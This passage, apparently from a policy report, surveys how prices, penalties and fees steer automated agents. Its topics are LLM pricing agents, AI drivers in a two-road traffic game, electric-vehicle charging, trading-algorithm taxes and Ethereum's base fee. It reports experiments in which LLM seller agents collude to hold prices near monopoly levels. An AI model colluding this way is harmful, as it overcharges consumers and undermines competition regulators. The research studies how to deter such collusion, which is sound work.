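The notices in *Institutional AI* told firms about fines and also advised them to diversify, so the advice may have produced some of the improvement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a penalty without any advice. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and an index measured their prices, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. When the prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability, the index was 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a written warning and 0.08 with the penalty. The agents saw only their after-penalty profit, and their written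 plans gave no clear sign that they knew about a regulator. These figures are rough because the study used only one model and seven runs per condition.

The penalty follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however large the overcharge, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price. Under Garra's formula, both firms eventually lose about 3% of what they overcharge if they keep their prices a fifth of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and about 99% if they keep them at the monopoly level.

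Like a corrective tax, this penalty discourages each further price increase. But the regulator has to know the competitive price, the monopoly price and the quantities sold. Garra could calculate the two prices from the demand formula, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate them.

Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices near the old competitive level. This pushed the two agents' prices below the new market's competitive level, without any penalty.

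### When collusion fails without penalties

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers can also disrupt collusion. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents told to value future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Sellers keep prices high because they expect a rival to notice a price cut and retaliate. Later retaliation doesn't deter a seller that cares only about the current round, and a seller that cannot see a price cut cannot respond to it.

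Other differences between the models had little effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and the markup was still 21%. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help in *Institutional AI* either.

Adding sellers had a less consistent effect. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The last two columns therefore use the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

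| Sellers | Price | Markup over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Markup over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist who owned all three would charge. With five sellers, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and the table gives the average of the lowest final prices. Prices with five sellers were closer to the competitive level than with two, but did not reach it.

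How well differences between agents protect against high prices also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent was impatient and 42% when one had less information.

A simple instruction not to collude, however, cut two patient GPT-5-mini agents' prices to 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. This seems to conflict with *Institutional AI*, in which the written ban made GPT-5 Mini's collusion worse. The results may differ because market division is harder to recognise than a high price, since competing firms also make more of whatever they produce cheaply. A seller has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether a seller had added one.

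Penalties seem most useful where a few patient sellers meet repeatedly, can see one another's prices and face little threat from new competitors. Elsewhere, it may be enough to admit more sellers or limit what they know about one another. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes two agents that gradually cut their output from 5 units each to 3.75, the best level for both, without communicating. In larger groups, agents that saw only total output did not learn to cooperate like this. A market operator could therefore publish totals and show each firm's figures only to the enforcer.

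### What a number can do by itself

A fee can remove the least valuable trades from a market that already works. If Chupilkin's call market charged 4 credits per trade, all three trades would still be worthwhile. At 6 credits the third would no longer be worthwhile, and losing it would make sense if each trade caused 6 credits of harm to outsiders. Fees on stock-market algorithms rely on the same effect. But no fee could have matched the switch from bargaining to a call market, which raised the average gain by about 39 credits per period, because the bargaining agents were already missing worthwhile trades without a fee.

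The effect of a fine depends on how often the enforcer can impose it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that sanctions deter collusion if the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-product example, that gain is $356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so the enforcer would have to impose it in at least 56% of rounds, compared with only 20% for a 100% fine. Raising the rate can make up for patchy monitoring, but if the enforcer never detects collusion, even a 100% fine deters no more than the written ban.

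## One signal to many similar agents: roads and electricity

The sellers in the last section kept prices high by cooperating, but agents sharing a road or a power line can do harm without cooperating. This can happen through a *synchronised response*, in which many agents react to the same signal in the same way at the same time. Such a response can remove the main advantage of using a price. In the computing pool, a small price rise removed a few of the least valuable jobs. If all the agents had the same threshold, the same rise would remove either no jobs or all of them.

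### Fifty drivers and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied synchronised responses in a simple traffic game. Fifty agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, commute every day on one of two identical roads. If a share *x* of them uses a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80*x* minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and the average trip for any other split is

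60 + 160(*x* − ½)².

If the drivers chose by tossing coins, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

Each agent received the rules, its own road and travel time for each of the past five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers ran the 60-day game ten times with each of four daily messages.

| Daily message | Drivers taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
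|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents synchronised through their own experience. In one run, 29 of the 50 took the same road on the second day. The next day all 29 switched to the other road, and 19 of the 21 drivers already using it stayed, which put 48 drivers on one road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning, so the jam alternated between the two roads.

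Agents read the warning that many drivers would probably switch to the emptier road. Because they believed it, about 96% of them stayed on the crowded road, so the jam remained and the forecast was wrong.

This crowded state is not an equilibrium. At a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and would arrive in 26.4 minutes. Yet only 7% of agents changed roads on an average day, and when the researchers continued the ten runs to day 100, none of the populations left the crowded state.

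The standard corrective toll would not help. At the even split, one more car delays each of the 25 drivers on its road by 1.6 minutes, so the toll would be equivalent to 40 minutes of delay on both roads. The even split is already an equilibrium, but the agents have no way to decide which of them should take which road.

### Who hears the warning

Warning about a quarter of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the rest received travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Averaging the two groups' choices explains most of this. About 70% of agents who see travel times take the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who read the warning. If 30% of agents get the warning, the share taking that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. Ezaki and colleagues observed the best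 result at a slightly lower share, with 12 of 50 agents warned.

Changing the message for everyone at once caused more disruption. When travel times replaced the warning on day 31, between 96% and 100% of agents took the empty road and jammed it. Trips took as long that day as they had before, but travel times fell to around 70 minutes over the next few weeks.

People playing the same game did much better. The researchers recruited 240 participants in twelve groups of 20 and paid them more for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, while GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96. About half the people took the emptier road under either message, but some nearly always followed the tip, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept their habits throughout the session. These stable differences probably kept the roads balanced,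 though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

When people shared the roads with agents, they learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with 96, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If owners bore their agents' delays, those who delegated the choice would have longer trips, to everyone else's benefit.

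How badly a population jams depends on the model. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash towards avoidance, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips. With reasoning mode switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, and its agents never locked onto one road. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, did lock onto one road under the tip alone, with trips of about 92 minutes, because its agents worked out for themselves that others might follow the tip. An operator cannot assume that a message that works for one model will work for its successor.

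### Why copies of a model find it hard to differ

Two agents that cannot communicate can make different choices either by being different to begin with or by choosing at random. Copies of one model are less likely to differ, and language models are poor at randomising.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the problem with open questions such as "name a city". When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of a model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often produced correct reasoning for choosing an obscure answer, but the copies then gave the same one. Pairing different models, assigning personas and raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, all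 reduced the matching, but none reduced it to the human rate.

Stronger models can do better in small games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the payoff from standard equilibrium play in almost all cases. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when the players needed to choose different actions from each other. The researchers did not test the two strong models in larger teams, where most of the smaller models fell below the equilibrium payoff.

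A strong model can also lose its advantage because other agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the smaller side gained a point and the rest lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Copies of the stronger model | Its average lead per round |
|---|---|
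| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

Six copies that lean the same way form the majority by themselves, so they lose whichever side they pick. With 11 copies, each agent lost 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if they had all tossed coins. The pilot had only one to three runs per setting, and the lead of a single copy could be chance, but both runs with six copies showed a clear loss.

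In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), agents decide each round whether to draw on a supply that can serve only some of them. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%. The comparison between model sizes is weak because other settings also varied between runs. Instructions had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, a group told to be optimistic overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds and a group told to be cautious in 25%. Caution also had a drawback, since some agents across the experiments went 100 rounds without getting a unit.

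### Devices that respond to prices

Electricity grids face a similar problem outside the laboratory. A water heater can heat its tank before an expensive period and stay off during it. A car charger given its owner's morning departure time can pick the cheapest hours of the night.

In 2006 and 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran an early trial with 112 homes on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. Some of the homes faced an electricity price that changed every five minutes. Before each change, every thermostat in this group submitted a bid, which was higher the further the room was from the temperature its owner wanted. A market matched the bids with the available supply and set one price, and heating with a lower bid had to wait. The researchers also imposed an artificial limit on a line that they treated as serving the homes. When demand approached the limit, the price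 rose until enough heating switched off. The market managed the line this way for about a year.

The bids varied with the temperature of each house, so a small price change switched off only a few heaters. The bids also let the market calculate how much demand would remain at each price before setting one.

Most tariffs today announce prices in advance instead of using bids. Danish households have been able to choose hourly billing since 2021, and *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (2025) notes that many charging companies offer services that automatically find the cheapest hours. Language models are starting to do this too. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) describes a system in which a model schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger.

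### A new peak in the cheapest hour

In Hirth (2026), *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, 100 homes that share one transformer, the equipment that lowers the voltage for a few streets, draw about 143 kilowatts on the busiest winter evenings. A home charger draws 11 kilowatts and can replace the energy used in a typical day's driving in under an hour. If fifty cars charge in the same cheapest hour, they alone draw 550 kilowatts. Engineers call this new maximum a *rebound peak*, and it falls in the middle of the night, when the grid used to have plenty of spare capacity.

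Grid operators have measured such peaks. In *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*, Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026) examined a Danish residential substation with many electric cars. Load rose to as much as 50% above the transformer's rating. Most of the overloads (76%) came between midnight and 6 a.m., when both the power and the network charge were cheapest. Almost none came in the evening hours that the tariff was supposed to relieve. This is a single substation, but five of the six field studies in Hirth's review also found new peaks. In an Alberta experiment with 202 car owners, a reward of 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for off-peak charging more than doubled the overloads on simulated transformers serving ten cars each.

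Demand can also build up while the price is high. *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025) simulates water heaters whose electricity is more expensive between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. They heat fully before the price rises, and by the end of the expensive period most are so cold that they have to restart together.

A peak tariff on each household reduces transformer overloads but does not eliminate them. Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues (2026), in *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices*, simulated the local grids that serve 5.1 million Swedish customers, with every private car electric. With charging habits recorded from real drivers, 0.5% of customers were on an overloaded transformer. When chargers in houses were set to minimise household bills under hourly prices, the share was 42%. Adding a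 charge on each household's highest monthly demand cut it to 6.9%. Houses then charged cars more slowly, but still at the same time.

Part of the jump from 0.5% to 42% occurs because the simulated chargers can draw 11 kilowatts, while the recorded cars averaged 4.7. In the simulation, prices also don't depend on how many cars respond to them, and that assumption matters even more.

### When demand moves the price

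If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, their demand raises the price in that hour. Hirth compared fixed prices with prices that respond to charging, for a Germany where half of all homes have cars with optimised charging. The local peak in demand rose by 260% with fixed prices, even after an adjustment for the extra electricity that cars use, and by 5% with responsive prices. Of the 38 simulation studies in the review, 34 had left out this price response.

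A simple formula from another paper, Hirth (2026), *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, shows how the spreading works. Suppose national demand, after subtracting wind and solar power, falls to a low point during the night and rises by *r* gigawatts per hour on either side of it. Batteries fill this valley from the bottom, because any battery charging at a more expensive time would gain by moving to a cheaper one. When the water level, so to speak, has risen by *D* gigawatts, the valley is 2*D*/*r* hours wide at the top and the batteries have taken in *D*²/*r* gigawatt-hours. If they need *E* in total, then

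*D* = √(*rE*).

With *r* = 5 and *E* = 125, the batteries raise the low point by 25 gigawatts and spread their charging over ten hours. A neighbourhood that holds four millionths of the total, or 500 kilowatt-hours, charges at 100 kilowatts at most. Under fixed prices, its fifty 5-kilowatt batteries would have charged at 250 kilowatts.

The formula also shows that the protection fails when only one neighbourhood adds batteries. If every neighbourhood in the country doubles its batteries, the local charging peak grows by only 41%, but if only one does, its peak doubles, because the national price hardly changes. A rich suburb full of electric cars could therefore overload its transformer while the national market works well. The Danish substation may be an example.

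The result also depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' devices will react. Hirth assumes they do, but notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. If the price is always based on what customers did last time, it can overshoot.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter analysed a market like this in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). The operator passes wholesale prices straight to consumers without knowing how they will respond. Stability depends on the ratio of consumers' price elasticity (the percentage by which their use changes when the price changes by 1%) to producers' price elasticity (the same measure for their output). As the ratio grows, prices become more volatile, and above 1 the system may become unstable.

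Suppose producers change output by 1% for each 1% change in price, so a 1% fall in demand also lowers the price by 1%. If consumers cut demand by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, a price that is accidentally 10% too high reduces demand by 5%. The next price is then 5% too low, the one after it 2.5% too high, and the swings die out. If automated chargers and batteries raise the consumers' response to 1.2%, the same initial error leads to a price 12% too low, then 14.4% too high, and the swings keep growing. They grow because the devices increase consumers' response relative to producers'. The size of each price move depends on producers' costs, not on a step size that someone chose badly.

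The Olympic Peninsula market avoided this problem by collecting bids first. Retailers can do something similar for their customers by submitting bids to the wholesale market that state how much power they will buy at each price.

### Breaking up the response

The simplest remedy is a random delay. In Great Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or stop in response to a schedule or a price. Owners can override the delay, and chargers must allow the maximum to be raised remotely to 30 minutes. The regulations also require chargers to come with preset off-peak hours, which without the delay would tend to make thousands of them start in the same second.

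The delay protects the second-to-second balance between supply and demand on the grid. If 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts start together at midnight, demand jumps by 7 megawatts. If the starts are spread over ten minutes, demand climbs by 0.7 megawatts a minute, which power stations can match. But if each car needs an hour, all 1,000 are still charging at ten past twelve, and the local transformer carries the full 7 megawatts. Random starts over five hours would cut the load to about 1.4 megawatts, but cars would then charge without regard to which of those hours is cheapest.

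It also matters that the randomness is built into the charger. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number and let the agent decide how to use it. The obvious rule was to choose one side for low numbers and the other for high ones, but the stronger model's choices matched it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The copies became less alike in some groups but did not regain their lead.

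In the mathematical model, the right amount of randomness grows with the number of similar agents. Suppose ordinary agents choose side A 60% of the time and stronger agents choose side B 80% of the time. In a large population where half the agents are stronger, each stronger agent has to replace more than two thirds of its choices with coin tosses to keep winning on average. If four fifths are stronger, each has to replace about 92%. A delay that suits a street with three electric cars may therefore be too short for a street with thirty.

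Sending different signals to different agents spreads demand more deliberately. In the water-heater simulation, dividing customers into three classes with different expensive hours smoothed the evening restart. But the operator then has to explain why neighbours pay different prices for power at the same hour, which is harder to defend as fair than a random delay. Individual offers can avoid some of this difficulty. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers with language-model assistants in Manhattan. The platform offered to pay selected drivers to move to areas that needed them. When the assistants could read the platform's rules, the share of declined offers fell from about 80% to 25%. The assistants all read the same rules, but the offers sent drivers to different places.

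Prices that follow local demand address the cause more directly. Brylle and colleagues want network charges that rise whenever a particular transformer is nearly full. A fixed timetable of cheap and expensive hours cannot do this, and it may create a new peak at the start of each cheap period. A field experiment with public chargers in Utrecht, also in Hirth's review, combined hourly power prices with a three-level charge based on the transformer's load. Transformers spent 21% less time congested. Perotti and colleagues suggest charging a group of households for its combined peak, so that neighbours gain by taking turns, but a person or software then has to arrange the turns. A price for one transformer also applies to few users, so a handful of identical chargers could make it swing.

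A direct limit on how much power the chargers may draw is the surest protection, and is safer than a price, as with the computing pool's cooling system. In the Alberta experiment, central management of the cars halved the overloads. In a Norwegian simulation by Zaferanlouei and colleagues, cited by Perotti and colleagues, a grid with 856 customers could handle electric cars in 18% to 27% of the fleet if they charged on arrival, 36% if they minimised their bills, and 100% if a scheduler with data on every limit in the grid managed their charging.

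Such a scheduler needs detailed information and the power to overrule owners, even one who has to leave at 3 a.m. Brylle and colleagues also argue that separate contracts for controlling each customer's devices would cost too much across whole residential areas. A grid operator can intrude less by using prices to influence charging hours on ordinary nights and capping the chargers only when a transformer is about to overload.

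## Fees and taxes on trading algorithms

Large numbers of autonomous agents have operated on stock exchanges for much longer than on the electricity grid. In 2000, the US stock market produced about 5 million trades and quotes a day. By late 2012, trading programs had raised the peak to 5 million a second. Regulators have several times changed a single parameter that applies to these programs, such as a fee or tax rate, and economists have measured the response.

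The results matter for a proposal to tax AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that because sending one more message costs an agent almost nothing, agents may bargain by brute force, query services at high speed or probe one another for weaknesses, and that this traffic could lead to flash crashes. They suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents. They add that this is "not without risks or downsides" but don't say what those are.

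Fees and taxes on trading algorithms are modeled on a tax on currency trades that the economist James Tobin proposed in the 1970s. Suppose the tax is 0.1% of the value of every purchase and sale. Somebody who buys and sells once a year pays 0.2% of the sum invested, while somebody who does so on each of 250 trading days pays 50% of it over the year. The tax therefore discourages short-term speculation, which Tobin blamed for unstable exchange rates, but hardly affects long-term investment.

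However, a transaction tax also falls on *market makers*, firms that offer to buy and sell all day so that others can trade whenever they like. Market makers earn the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the price at which they buy and the higher price at which they sell. In the theoretical model in *Transaction Taxes in a Price Maker/Taker Market* (Rosenthal, Thomas and Wang, 2013), a transaction tax widens this spread by many times the tax itself.

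### Canada's fee on messages

The Canadian regulator IIROC monitors share trading and recovers its costs from dealers and exchanges. Until April 2012, it divided the bill according to trading volume. It then began charging for each trade and each message, meaning any order, change, cancellation or trade. Flanagan (2012), in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*, reports that IIROC wanted the bill to reflect what drives its costs. In the first month, a message cost about 0.022 Canadian cents and a trade about 5.5 cents.

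Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders*, compared trading in 248 large Canadian companies in March and April 2012. Their data identified each trader by a code, and they classified 94 of the 3,516 codes as message-intensive. These 94 produced 82% of all messages, and each averaged 250,000 messages and about 5,000 trades a day.

After the fee change, total messages fell by about 30% and the bid-ask spread widened by 9%. The study had no untaxed market for comparison, and some of the fall in messages could be due to lower trading in April, when the average value traded per company fell to $14.7 million a day from $19.3 million in March. But messages from message-intensive traders fell from about 16.9 million to 11.6 million a day, while those from all other traders only fell from 3.1 million to 3.0 million, which suggests that the fee also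 contributed. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that high-frequency traders' messages fell by about 20%.

### How a message fee widens the spread

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01. News then raises the share's value to $20.03. Until the market maker cancels the old offer, anyone quick enough can buy at $20.01 and gain 2 cents. Market makers therefore constantly send the exchange messages to replace their quotes, and most of these messages never lead to a trade.

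If each message costs money, the market maker will ignore some small changes in value. Its quotes are then out of date more often, and it loses more to traders who notice. To cover the losses, it might widen its spread, buying at $19.98 and selling at $20.02. An investor who sends one order a year then gets a worse price because of a fee on traders who send 250,000 messages a day.

The Canadian data fit this account. In the five minutes after a trade, prices moved further against whoever had posted the quote than they had before the fee. This extra loss exceeded the gain from the wider spread, so people who posted quotes earned less per trade.

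The size of the response is harder to explain because the fee was so small. If a quote for 200 shares is one cent out of date, the market maker stands to lose $2. Paying 0.022 cents to cancel it is worthwhile even if the chance of that loss is only 1 in 9,000. Malinova and colleagues think much of the response came from uncertainty about the fee, which nobody knew in advance. IIROC divided each month's costs afterwards, so the fee per message depended on how many messages everyone else had sent.

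That method also moves the price in the wrong direction, raising it when traffic falls, whereas a congestion price would fall. Malinova and colleagues estimate that IIROC had to recover about $850,000 a month from roughly 3.3 billion messages, or 0.026 cents each. Because the cost is fixed, a 30% drop in messages would raise the price to 0.037 cents, which may drive away more of the remaining users.

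Electronic traders' share of the regulator's bill rose from around 80% to over 95%, but other traders bore some of the burden. Large institutions paid wider spreads but earned more on orders that accepted another trader's quote, and their overall returns did not change significantly. Small investors paid about the same spread as before, but their returns within the day fell by about $2.40 for every $10,000 traded. Nearly half of their trading came from *limit orders*, which wait at a fixed price until someone accepts, and these orders did worse. Malinova and colleagues had predicted no such effect on slow traders.

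### Taxes in France and Italy

France and Italy taxed share purchases and added a charge on high-frequency orders. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) and *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) describe the main terms of these measures at the time.

| | France, from August 2012 | Italy, from March 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on purchases | 0.2% | 0.12% on an exchange, 0.22% elsewhere; 0.02 points lower from 2014 |
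| Companies covered | Value of at least €1 billion | Value of at least €500 million |
| High-frequency charge | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Charge applies when | Trader changes or cancels over two thirds of orders | Share of changed or cancelled orders exceeds 60% |
| Share derivatives | Untaxed | Taxed from September 2013 |

France and Italy taxed only the change in a buyer's holdings over the day. A program that bought 10,000 shares in the morning and sold them by the close owed nothing on the purchase. The main tax therefore missed most high-frequency trading, leaving only the small extra charge to discourage it. Italy also exempted pension funds and some market making, and Coelho describes France's exemption for market makers as broader.

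Coelho estimates that turnover in France fell by 24% in the first month of the tax. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that it fell by about 10% over a longer period. Shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, as Tobin might have hoped, but market quality declined moderately. Trading barely fell in the most active shares, where the exchange paid high-frequency traders rebates for posting quotes.

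Some of the early fall in trading came from investors buying in July instead of August to avoid the tax, just as the computing pool's users could bring jobs forward into a half-price week. After accounting for these short-run effects, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes*, found only weak evidence of a lasting fall. They also found weak evidence that share prices became less volatile.

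Estimates of how strongly fast traders responded are even less certain. Coelho's 2014 draft put the elasticity of high-frequency trading at −135. A later abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Against a financial transactions tax* (2015) reproduces, put it at about −9. Even at −9, a 1% rise in trading costs would reduce this trading by about 9%. The tax raised much less than the governments projected, partly because their forecasts mostly assumed that traders would keep trading as before.

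### Where the trading went

Traders can also avoid a tax by moving to something similar that is untaxed. An older study that Coelho cites found that trading in Stockholm fell by 60% after Sweden introduced a 1% tax on share trades in the 1980s, and that much of it moved to London. France and Italy prevented this by taxing trades in their own companies' shares, wherever those trades took place.

But French investors could still avoid the tax with a *contract for difference*, which pays them the change in a share's price without requiring them to own the share. Italy closed much of this gap by extending its tax to derivatives.

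Italy's higher rate for trades away from exchanges had the clearest effect. These trades made up about 30% of trading in Italian shares, but that proportion fell sharply when the tax began. Trading on the Milan exchange dipped only temporarily. The difference between the two rates apparently changed where shares were traded. Capelle-Blancard compared taxed companies with German companies and smaller Italian ones, and found no net change in spreads. Volatility fell slightly or did not change.

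Italy had also tried a penalty on excessive messages. From April 2012, a firm paid 1 to 2.5 euro cents for each order beyond 100 orders per trade, up to €1,000 a day. Capelle-Blancard found no meaningful effect on spreads or volatility, and the penalty's design may explain why. Canada's message-intensive traders sent about 50 messages per trade, so a similar firm in Milan would usually have stayed below the limit. A firm far above the limit would have reached the daily maximum after 40,000 to 100,000 excess orders and paid nothing for further orders that day, whereas a corrective tax has to keep charging for additional harm.

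### The US tick-size pilot

The best-designed test changed the *tick size*, the smallest step between quoted prices. US shares priced above $1 normally have a tick of one cent. From October 2016 to September 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) raised it to five cents for the shares of about 1,200 small companies. Supporters hoped wider spreads would reward market makers and increase trading in these shares.

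The exchanges divided the companies at random into three groups of about 400 and a control group. In the first group, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In the second, most trades had to use five-cent steps too. The third had the same limits plus a rule favouring venues that displayed the best quotes. The control group kept its existing price steps, and the exchanges had to publish market data and an assessment of the results (Federal Register, 2015). Random assignment removes most of the doubt that affects the Canadian study, since a quiet month would affect all the groups alike.

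A share might have a natural spread of 2 cents. An investor who buys 200 shares and then sells them pays $4 in spread. With a five-cent tick, the spread cannot be less than 5 cents, so the same trades cost $10. Market makers would like to win this more profitable business with a slightly better price, but the rule forbids it. They queue at the same price instead, which increases *depth*, the number of shares available at the best price.

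The pilot produced both effects. Spreads widened and depth increased, mainly in shares whose spread had been below five cents, and small orders became more expensive. It is less clear whether greater depth made large orders cheaper. Some trading also moved to exchanges that charged traders for posting quotes and paid those who accepted them. On such an exchange, a trader could in effect pay to get ahead of the queue elsewhere. The SEC let the pilot end, and the companies' shares went back to a one-cent tick.

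### Two numbers still waiting in late 2026

In September 2024, the SEC moved in the other direction by adopting a half-cent tick for some widely traded shares. It also lowered the cap on the *access fee*, which an exchange charges a trader for accepting a quote, from 0.3 to 0.1 cents per share. A fee of 0.3 cents is 30% of a one-cent tick but 60% of a half-cent tick, so cutting the tick alone could have made differences in fees matter more than differences in quoted prices.

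Neither change has taken effect. A court rejected a challenge to them in October 2025, and the SEC then gave firms until November 2026 to comply. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed both until November 2027, because firms had too many other system changes to make in 2026. The largest exchanges and a securities-industry association had asked for more time. Investor groups had opposed a narrower request from one exchange, which also wanted a higher fee limit. The technical burden may be real, but regulatory capture can also begin with regular requests from firms that have a large stake in a parameter's value.

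The numbers could change again before then. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the SEC's trading director expects staff to make recommendations on both alongside a decision on the rule that stops a trading venue from ignoring a better quote on another exchange. That decision will probably come in early 2027.

### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents would probably respond to a fee at least as quickly as trading programs did. Canada's message-intensive traders began to cut back on messages in the last days of March, before the fee started. It would be harder to make the fee reduce only the harmful messages.

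Some agents will do work like a market maker's, for example by keeping offers of spare computing capacity up to date. Others will check prices or look for fraud. A flat fee per message charges these agents the same rate as spammers. Suppose an agent exchanges five messages with each of 200 sellers, at a tenth of a cent per message. The search costs $1, which hardly matters for a $500 laptop but adds 25% to the cost of a $4 cable. The agent would contact fewer sellers when buying cheap goods, so sellers of those goods would face less competition.

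A free allowance with a steep charge above it would spare most ordinary messages if the limit is low enough and the charge has no daily maximum. Owners could avoid the charge by dividing the work among many agents, so the allowance would have to apply to each owner. This requires reliable identities, and Tomašev and colleagues propose registering every agent under its verified owner. Agents could also pack ten questions into one message, but a charge for the computing time each message uses would be harder to avoid this way.

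Agents may be able to avoid a fee more easily than shareholders can avoid a tax. France and Italy could tax a trade in London because a share is issued by an identifiable company and has a recorded owner. But two agents that want to negotiate can use another channel. A fee is therefore more likely to work where agents need something that only the taxed system provides, such as a payment service or access to a shared database.

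Tomašev and colleagues also propose raising transaction costs automatically when activity surges, to slow a chain reaction before it spreads. This might stop a flood of pointless requests. But if real news caused the surge, the fee would discourage agents from updating their offers just when those offers were going out of date fastest. An operator would need to tell these cases apart within seconds, or pause trading so that nobody could exploit old offers.

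Slow rule-making is another problem. The half-cent tick will take effect more than three years after the SEC adopted it, if it takes effect at all. In that time, the owners of AI agents would probably replace the underlying models several times, so a fee based on the old models' behaviour could be wrong from its first day.

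## Ethereum's transaction fee: a price set by formula

While the SEC has needed years to change one cap on a fee, Ethereum changes its main fee every 12 seconds without needing anyone's approval. Ethereum is a blockchain on which people and programs send money, trade and lend.

Every 12 seconds, one of the computers that maintain Ethereum can add a block of transactions to the shared record. The other computers have to repeat the block's calculations, so Ethereum limits how much work a block may contain. It measures this work in *gas*. A simple payment takes 21,000 units, and more complicated transactions take more. Ordinary users compete for space in the block with trading bots, which may need to get a transaction into the next block to profit from a price change.

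Until August 2021, Ethereum sold space in its blocks through a *first-price auction*. Users named a price per unit of gas, the block producer usually took the highest bids, and the winners paid what they had offered. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, compares this to buying a house, where a sensible offer depends on what other buyers will offer. A posted price is more like shopping on Amazon, where customers only decide whether the product is worth the price.

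### How the fee moves

Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP 1559*, proposed a posted price called the *base fee*, and Ethereum adopted a later version of the plan on 5 August 2021. All transactions in a block pay the same base fee per unit of gas, and Ethereum destroys the money. Users can add a tip for the block producer, and they set a cap on the total they will pay. After each block, this formula sets the next base fee:

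new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target).

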